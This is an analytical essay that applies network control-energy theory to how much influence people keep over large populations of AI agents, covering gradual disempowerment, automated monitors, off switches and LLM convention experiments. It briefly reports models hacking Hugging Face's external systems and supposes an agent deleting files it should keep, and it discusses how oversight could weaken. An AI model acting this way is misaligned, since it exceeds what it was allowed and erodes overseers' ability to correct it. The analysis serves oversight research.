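A feedback law is a rule that calculates each signal from the current state of the network. Suppose the operator knows the network exactly, there is no noise, and all signals enter through the same drivers as before. If the rule takes the network from rest to the target x, it uses at least the minimum control energy, x' W⁻¹ x, because that is the lowest energy of any list of signals that reaches x. It can match the minimum by recalculating, at each step, the lowest-energy way to reach x in the time left. The same argument applies to a nonlinear network, although its minimum has no such simple formula.

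Engineers often write the control input as u = K x + v, where K x is the feedback and v is a command from the operator. The command v can be small even when reaching the target takes a lot of energy, but the driver still has to deliver all of u.

Feedback is useful because real operators do not know the network exactly. In the example of the two listeners who keep 50 and 60 per cent of their opinions, where reaching the target takes 68 units of energy, the minimum-energy input should leave the second listener at −0.68. If that listener actually keeps 59 per cent, the same input leaves them at −0.52, an error of nearly a quarter. An operator who measures the opinions along the way can notice the difference and adjust the input.

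However, the corrections also take energy, at least 68d² for an error of length d in the hardest direction. If only the driver nodes have sensors, the operator may not detect the error.

Feedback at other nodes is more powerful because it changes A. In the 10-node chain where each link halves the signal, suppose every node after the first has a repeater that measures the previous node's value and adds the missing half. The signal no longer fades, so the operator can move the last node by one unit with a pulse of 1 instead of 512. The energy of the operator's own signal falls from 262,144 to 1. Each of the nine repeaters adds a signal of 1/2, which has energy 1/4, so the total energy is 3.25.

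This is consistent with the lower bounds, because the chain now has an independent input at every node. The operator sends only one signal but depends on nine other devices to act on it correctly. The repeaters, like an amplifying chain, also pass on noise and other people's signals.

### Feedback at many nodes of a nonlinear network

Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks*, simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators with an average of four links each. They used feedback to try to make every oscillator follow the regular motion of an outside reference oscillator. "Flatness" means the operator can work out a node's whole state, and the input it needs, from one measured variable and its rates of change. In the main version, each controlled node has its own sensor and its own signal.

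They measured the average squared signal relative to what the same controlled nodes would need if the network had no links. A ratio of 1 means that the links don't change the energy needed. At a given link strength, the ratio fell as more nodes were controlled, and it approached 1 when all 100 were. When only a few nodes were controlled, each had to counteract the influence of many uncontrolled neighbours, but the ratio still stayed close to 1 unless the links were strong.

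The best choice of nodes depended on how many the operator could control. Starting with the hubs gave the most accurate results when few nodes were controlled, while starting with the least connected nodes took the least energy. With only 10 controlled nodes, the oscillators were less synchronised at most link strengths than with no control.

A second version used one sensor for each pair of nodes. Half of the signals had to act through the link between the paired nodes, and the size of these signals was inversely proportional to the link's strength. With weak links, the relative energy could exceed 100, and some simulated networks ran out of control.

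The energy in the main version shows no sign of exponential growth, but the task is easy because all nodes have the same target and the links pull uncontrolled nodes towards their controlled neighbours. Steering each oscillator to a different motion would be a much harder test. The ratio also does not show the total energy, because the reference energy rises in proportion to the number of controlled nodes. Every network had 100 nodes, so the results do not show how fast the energy grows with network size.

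These studies calculated the energies rather than measuring them. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues simulated their oscillators, Chen and colleagues calculated the behaviour of their circuit, and Li and colleagues combined recorded wireless traffic with assumed linear dynamics. A direct test would steer the same physical circuit or set of oscillators to the same targets through different numbers of drivers and measure the input each time.

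## People with few inputs into AI-mediated systems

An engineer who steers a network through a few driver nodes can often add more nodes if the energy needed is too high. Some researchers fear that people will have fewer and fewer inputs into the systems they depend on, because AI will do most of the work inside them. The theory of control energy can help work out when this would matter, but it assumes conditions that AI systems may not meet.

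### Gradual disempowerment as a rise in nodes per driver

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover by AI. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. For example, a government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI takes over the work. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, since economic power affects politics and culture. They think the result could be irreversible.

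The argument is qualitative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario and a similar one, and criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without saying so.

We can express the worry in the linear model by treating each AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision) as a node. Each person who makes independent decisions supplies an input signal. When an agent replaces an employee, the organisation loses an input and gains a node, and both changes raise the number of nodes per driver.

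Suppose 100 agents form a stable symmetric network whose largest eigenvalue is 0.9. By the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues, the worst-case energy is at least 0.23 if 50 people each steer one agent directly, and at least 2.2 × 10⁸ if only one person does.

No published work seems to apply control-energy bounds to people's influence over AI systems, so applying them here is an inference. Researchers have applied other parts of control theory to language models, but mostly to one model at a time. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines reachable outputs similarly. *GenCtrl* (2026) provides a toolkit for testing the controllability of generative models, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys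 the field. These papers concern what one user can make one model do, which is a different question from how much effort a few people need to steer thousands of agents that also influence each other.

### How many agents there are per person

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

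People see very little of this work in detail. Automated monitors check every action before an agent carries it out, and they analysed more than a billion decisions in August. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people, which is one case for roughly every 4.5 million decisions.

Besides these 50 cases, human inputs include the tasks that employees give the agents. Neither Mint nor The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the number of people who assign these tasks, which greatly affects the energy in the model. If 1,000 people each steered one of the 30,000 agents, there would be 30 nodes per driver, and with a largest eigenvalue of 0.9 the minimum worst-case energy would be about 86. If 100 people did so, with the same eigenvalue, it would be about 4 × 10²⁶. Both energies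 are illustrative, since nobody has measured the eigenvalues of such a system.

The ratio of nodes to drivers may rise much further. In one future Anthropic describes, AI does most AI development while people still set the research direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that a company of 100 people could then do the work of an organisation of 100,000. If the work one person does now counts as one node, there would be 1,000 nodes per driver, for which the same formula gives at least 5 × 10⁹⁰.

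### One broadcast to 100 agents

A small example shows which kinds of steering would be harder. Suppose 100 agents each have the same number of neighbours. Each agent also has a value, which could be how cautiously it works or how much time it spends on one kind of task. At every step, each agent averages its value with those of its neighbours, keeps 90 per cent of the result, and adds a signal that a person broadcasts to all the agents.

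If all agents start at rest, they always have the same value x, which follows

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t)

Over a long horizon, W for this single equation is 1/(1 − 0.81), so moving every agent by one unit takes an energy of 0.19. That state has length 10, the square root of the sum of 100 ones. Reaching a state of length one in the same direction moves every agent by 0.1 and takes an energy of 0.0019.

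If the agents are exactly alike, no other state is reachable, as with the two leaves of the star.

Slight differences between the agents can make the network controllable. If the network stays symmetric with a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, the broadcast bound still applies, and reaching the hardest pattern of length one takes at least 2.2 million units of energy, more than a billion times as much as moving all agents together.

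The true figure is again probably much higher, because the agents are very similar. Suppose they all follow the averaging rule closely, but their responses to the broadcast typically differ from the average by one per cent. The part of the signal that can separate them then has length 0.1, compared with 10 for the common part. By the counting argument, applied to this part alone, the hardest pattern takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁰ units. Even the easiest pattern that leaves the agents' average unchanged takes at least 19 units. Moving one agent by a unit while the others stay at rest also takes about 19 or more, which is 100 times as much as moving all 100 agents by a unit.

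The contrast is just as clear if the strength of the broadcast is capped at 1. A steady broadcast can then move every agent by up to 10 units, but there is at least one pattern that the broadcaster can never produce at a length greater than 0.003, however long he tries.

A person who controls only the broadcast can therefore set the agents' common direction but not the details. How far this applies to real systems depends on several assumptions, each of which may be wrong.

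### Instructions that fade and instructions that last

The calculation assumes that 10 per cent of every signal's effect disappears at each step. If only 1 per cent disappears, the minimum energy for the hardest pattern drops from 2.2 million to 0.0015, which is too low to rule anything out.

AI agents can preserve instructions very well. Software copies text without errors, so a message can pass through a thousand agents and arrive unchanged, as in the one-way chain with link weights of 1. An agent can also save an instruction in a file and reread it before every task.

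Suppose a supervisor can write to any one of 100 separate agents at each step, and wants to move each agent by 0.1, up or down as he chooses. If the agents keep 90 per cent of their values from step to step, his changes to the first agents have almost entirely faded by the time he reaches the last. He has to push the early ones much harder to compensate, which brings the total energy to about 60 million, compared with 1 if the agents kept their full values.

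In both cases, the supervisor can still correct any single agent with little energy by visiting it last. Forgetting is a problem only when he wants many different settings to hold at once.

Agents that delegate work often summarise or rephrase the instructions they received. A condition in the original may be lost this way, and the next agent cannot restore it. Measuring how much of the original survives each handover would give a rough idea of how fast human influence fades.

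Agents can also amplify a person's input, since a one-sentence request may set off days of work. As in other amplifying networks, they also amplify mistakes and other people's instructions.

The time between human inputs also matters. Anthropic found that, in the longest sessions of its programming agent Claude Code, the agent's working time before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. If the broadcaster in the example can send a signal only at every tenth step, each signal shrinks to 35 per cent of its original strength before the next one arrives, and the minimum energy for the hardest pattern rises from 2.2 million to about 3 × 10⁸⁸. Longer gaps do not weaken instructions that the agents store without loss.

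Lasting signals probably help less when one broadcast has to separate nearly identical agents, because old and new signals then have similar effects, as in Olshevsky's analysis.

### How many independent signals people have

In the linear model, each signal is one number per step. A person writing to AI agents can put far more into a message. For example, one person can send 100 agents the same list of 100 instructions, one for each agent. If each agent reliably reads its own line, the message contains 100 independent signals.

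Probably the strongest reason to doubt the pessimistic reading is that the drivers in the theorem are signals rather than people, and one person can send many signals through language. Adding agents then raises the number of nodes per driver only if the number of separate instructions grows more slowly than the number of agents.

But the person still has to decide what each of the 100 agents should do. If he asks another agent to work out the instructions from a short description of his aims, all 100 agents receive signals, but he supplied only the description. The rest of what the instructions contain depends on how well the other agent infers what he wants. A company with 30,000 agents and a few hundred employees could work well this way, as long as the agents that turn broad aims into detailed instructions do so correctly.

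There can also be fewer independent inputs than people. If ten people always send the same signal, they count as one input in the theorem. Millions of voters choosing between two candidates jointly make one choice, which cannot set a separate policy on every question. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture could be relevant here, because if many people form their opinions with the help of the same AI system, their signals become more alike and the number of independent inputs falls, even though nobody has lost the right to vote or complain.

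### What counts as effort

The sum of squares makes sense for a voltage, but it is hard to justify for instructions, where the effort is mostly the time people need to think of them, write them and check the results.

Measuring control effort by the sum of the absolute signals, instead of the sum of their squares, would not change much. The first sum is never smaller than the square root of the second, so in the broadcast example an energy of 2.2 million means a total signal of at least about 1,500 units. If the energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so does this total, but with half the exponent.

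Measuring effort by the length of the text a person types, instead of by energy, could remove the exponential growth. Typing "one million" takes hardly more effort than typing "one", because the number of digits in a number grows only with its logarithm. If agents respond in proportion to the number, a signal that grows exponentially with the number of agents requires an instruction whose length grows only in proportion to the number of agents. *Taming AI Bots* uses time in a similar way and mentions a prompt engineer's working day as a possible limit.

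Agents probably wouldn't respond like this. Telling an agent to be a million times more careful won't have a million times the effect, and someone has to supply the money for a million-dollar budget. The high-energy patterns also require the signals to cancel almost exactly, so the person would need to know, to many decimal places, how every agent responds. If the response levels off as the signals get stronger, those patterns may be impossible to reach through the broadcast, however the operator measures effort.

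For human influence, the hours of attention a goal requires may therefore be a more useful measure. The number of agents that need different instructions probably predicts those hours better than the sum of squared inputs does.

### Broad aims and detailed ones

Much of what people want from AI systems is broad. They may want all agents to follow the law, protect private data and stop when told to. In the example, moving every agent by one unit takes 0.19 units of energy whether there are 100 agents or 30,000, as long as the broadcast reaches all of them.

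If a person can speak to only one agent and the others hear the message only through their neighbours, the energy needed to raise the average across agents grows as the square of the number of agents, as in the model of Yan and colleagues. For 30,000 agents it reaches 170 million units, so people might want to keep a channel that reaches every agent directly.

Accepting a result close to the target also helps when the aim is mostly broad, but not when the aim is the differences between agents.

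Safety can depend on controlling individual agents. If one agent among 30,000 starts deleting files it should keep, people need to find and correct that agent without disrupting the others. Telling all the agents to delete fewer files would be a poor solution. At Anthropic, software does most of this work. The Business Times reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions in August, or about 21,000 out of a billion. Like the repeaters in the chain from the previous section, such monitors supply control signals throughout the network, and people depend on them to work correctly.

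Detailed control is also necessary to hold a system in place. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that AI systems will follow existing incentives more effectively, including those that are bad for people. The energy formula leaves this out because it treats the operator's signals as the only inputs. We can add the incentives as a drift d that pushes on every agent at each step:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + d

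If the drift pushes every agent up by 0.1, the person can cancel it with a steady broadcast of −0.1, which takes 0.01 units of energy per step. If it pushes half of the agents up and half down, and the agents are otherwise identical, no broadcast changes the difference between the two halves. The obstacle is then the number of inputs rather than the energy, as in Cowan and colleagues' result on holding several quantities at chosen values.

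This may match the concern about gradual disempowerment better than the worst-case energy does. People want to prevent many different things from slowly getting worse, and they rarely want to move society into an arbitrary state at one moment.

### Changing the agents instead of instructing them

The theorems also assume that A stays fixed. People who own or regulate AI systems can retrain the agents, change which ones communicate, assign some of them to another supervisor or switch them off. These actions change A or B, not just the signals in u, so the original energy bound no longer applies.

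*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a way to change A directly. It divides agency into three dimensions and describes "agency sliders" that adjust the LLM's internal representations along them, instead of relying on instructions or checking outputs. In the linear model, such a slider could weaken a self-loop or a link so that an agent's own tendencies fade faster.

Stopping an activity is simpler than steering a system into a chosen state. Bloomberg's Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people who ordered the pause needed only the authority and the technical means to stop part of the system.

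If all 30,000 agents run on the same model, retraining it changes every one of them, and the change lasts. Retraining is still a kind of broadcast, though. It can make all the agents more cautious, but to make one more cautious and another less so, people have to give them different instructions or different training.

A redesign can also involve a trade-off. In the 100-agent example, people might lower the largest eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.5 so that the agents forget unwanted changes faster. Moving all agents together to a state of length one would still take only 0.0075 units of energy, but the minimum for the hardest pattern would rise from 2.2 million to 3 × 10⁵⁷. This design makes sense if people want the agents to return to a safe common state after any disturbance, but it is a bad choice if they want to use the same broadcast to give each agent a lasting task of its own.

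The power to change A only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because people might lose that power too. If AI systems write the code, test the new versions and advise the officials who decide whether to approve them, a redesign goes through the network that people want to change. Switching the agents off also becomes harder when hospitals, banks or power companies depend on them, because people might be unwilling to accept the disruption even if the off switch works.

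The most useful protection in this model is an input that does not depend on the rest of the network. Examples are a separate way to stop each group of agents, staff who can do essential work without the agents, and regulators who can inspect the system with their own tools. Such an input counts even if it goes unused for years, because the theory concerns which signals people can send when they need to.

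### Groups of agents that settle on a convention

Experiments on groups of language-model agents suggest that a few inputs can sometimes change a whole group's behaviour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The agents remember only their last few games, usually five, and aren't told that they belong to a larger group.

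In groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, all agents settled on the same letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the four models, but took longer for the oldest, Llama-2-70b. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that already agreed on one of two letters, and added "committed" agents that always chose the other. The rest of the group switched once the committed agents made up a large enough share, which ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b. The Llama-3-70B groups had 48 members, so 2 per cent is about one agent. In a similar experiment with people, the committed minority had to be about 25 per cent of the group.

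The share of committed agents needed also depended on which letter the group started with. Groups tended to prefer one of the two letters, and it took more committed agents to overturn agreement on that letter. With Llama-3.1-70B, groups that started on the less popular letter abandoned it without any committed agents, so someone who wanted such a group to use that letter would have to keep intervening.

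These results are the shares of committed agents needed to tip a population, not input energies. Ashery and colleagues did not measure the effort needed to supply those agents. Committed agents also act at every encounter throughout the test, whereas the energy formula counts signals of any size at any time. The experiment is closer to pushing a nonlinear network from one resting state to another, because a convention maintains itself once most agents have adopted it.

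The target was also about as simple as possible, since every agent had to choose the same one of two letters. Nobody tried to make the 24 agents hold 24 different conventions, which would be the equivalent of a detailed pattern. The experiment supports the idea that a few inputs can set a common direction, but it does not test whether they can impose a detailed pattern.

Larger groups may behave differently. Ashery and colleagues tested committed minorities only in groups of 24 or 48, so the results do not show whether a group needs a fixed share of committed agents or a fixed number. In a group of 30,000, a threshold of 25 per cent would mean 7,500 committed agents, and 2 per cent would mean 600. If one committed agent is enough in a group of any size, people could change a convention very easily, but so could an attacker. The agents in the game also met at random, whereas agents in a company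 mostly work with particular others and have tasks that give them reasons to prefer one option over another.

### Data for a real organisation

To replace the assumed numbers with measured ones, researchers would first have to decide how to define an agent's state. The state could be the share of time the agent spends on each task, how often it asks for permission, or how strictly it follows a certain rule. They would then need records of the state at regular intervals and of every instruction people gave.

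Researchers could use such records to estimate A and B by regression. Each agent has one unknown weight for every agent and for every human signal, so n agents and m signals have n(n + m) weights. Each time step provides one equation per agent, so the records must cover at least n + m steps. For 100 agents and ten signals, this is 11,000 weights and 110 steps. For 30,000 agents and 1,000 signals, it is 930 million weights and 31,000 steps, unless researchers know in advance that most of the links are missing. Random variation in the agents' behaviour would considerably increase the number of steps needed.

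Records of normal operation may not be enough. If people's signals vary randomly and nothing else disturbs the agents, the state hardly ever moves in the directions that take the most energy, so the records contain almost no information about those directions. Researchers would have to disturb individual agents on purpose, for example by changing the instructions of a few chosen at random, and track the effect on the others.

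This is easier with AI agents than with people. A company can run a copy of a group of agents in a closed test environment, give it different instructions, and restart it from the same state. It can also repeat the test with 50, 100 and 200 agents while keeping the number of human signals fixed, which would show how the required input grows with the number of agents.

Testing agents one at a time would not be enough, because preferences can develop through their interactions. In one of Ashery and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-70B, the agents chose each of two letters about equally often in their first two games. By the third game, their experiences with other agents led them to choose one letter 56 per cent of the time, and the groups' later choices amplified this difference.

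Researchers would also have to check whether a linear model fits. If it does, doubling an instruction's strength should double the response, and the response to two instructions together should equal the sum of the separate responses. The estimate would be out of date if the company replaced the model or reorganised the agents.

Measuring the effort behind human input requires different data, such as the hours people spend writing instructions, reviewing work and correcting mistakes. Researchers could compare these hours with the resulting changes to see whether a correction twice as large takes twice as much time, four times as much or no more. They would also need to find out which human signals are independent, and how many of the instructions agents receive come from other agents.

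Companies publish very little of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. These figures help estimate the number of nodes and the amount of supervision, but not how strongly one agent influences another. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the available evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

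Even outsiders with special access may be unable to publish what they find. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Complete records of how its agents communicate and respond to instructions would probably be at least as sensitive, so the first estimates of A and B may have to come from test groups that researchers build themselves.
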